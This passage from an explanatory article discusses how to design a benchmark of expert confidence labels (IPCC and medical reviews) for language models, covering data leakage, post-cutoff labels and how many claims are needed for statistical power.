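A climate test would be harder to protect this way. A tester can easily block the IPCC's site and the ClimateX file, but many papers, news stories and government pages repeat IPCC findings with their labels. Blocking every page that mentions the IPCC would also remove much of the useful evidence. The main score should therefore come from models without web access. A separate run with search would show how well a chatbot can look up the experts' view, as long as the tester keeps a record of the pages it opened.

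### Using labels newer than the model

With search turned off, a model can still reproduce labels from its training data. Jung and colleagues avoided this by testing their main set of models on 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among them. For newer models, they used 185 reviews from July 2025 to September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on these with the filter on, and six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

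Newer models may have seen older labels in training, so SciConBench (2026) adds reviews every month. Its live dashboard tests models on a fixed core set, which makes them comparable over time, and on each month's new reviews. If a newer model improved only on the core set, leakage would be a likely reason.

The IPCC can't supply labels that quickly. Experts reviewed the first draft of Working Group I's part of the Seventh Assessment Report from 10 August to 2 October 2026, according to the IPCC (2026). The other two working groups' drafts were due to follow from October. Draft labels would make a poor standard because authors may change them after review, and registered reviewers can already download the text. The first final labels of this cycle may come from a special report on cities, which the IPCC plans to publish in March 2027. The report combining all three volumes is due by late 2029.

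A tester could prepare the method now, write the claims on the day a report comes out, and test models that already exist. A new label may still repeat an old one. If the IPCC again calls the human cause of warming "unequivocal", a model could answer correctly by remembering the 2021 report. Parts of a claim whose labels have changed are more informative, because a model that relies on memory would give the old rating.

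### How many claims are enough?

Jung and colleagues calculated the smallest difference between two models that their test could reliably detect. For a typical test, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is:

smallest difference = 2.8 × standard deviation ÷ √number of questions

The standard deviation measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. The team estimated it from a trial run of 100 questions and found that 268 questions were enough to detect a difference of 0.037.

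Measuring separation takes more claims, because each two-part claim scores only 1, 0 or −1. If the standard deviation were 0.8, a comparison of two models on the 19 sentences in the ClimateX test set would reveal only a large difference, of 0.51 or more. It would take about 125 claims to detect a difference of 0.2 and about 500 to detect 0.1. The calculation should count whole claims rather than pairs, because pairs from the same claim aren't independent. In a three-part claim, one misjudged part can cause errors in two of the three pairs.

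The most useful material is also the scarcest. Koneru and colleagues' collection has only 13 findings labelled "low", so it could supply at most 13 claims that each contain a different low-confidence part. ClimateX may have around 500 sentences with conflicting labels, but in many of them the labels probably differ by only one level.

A tester can find more low-confidence labels in full IPCC chapters and in medical reviews. Specialists could also write new claims, as they did for *SFBench*. Findings that the IPCC states as fact can supply more of the settled parts. Because the test deliberately includes so many low-confidence parts, it isn't a random sample of expert opinion, so the tester should report how well a model separates parts for each size of gap between their labels. A model that orders "very high" and "low" correctly but not "high" and "medium" may be doing as well as the labels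 allow.
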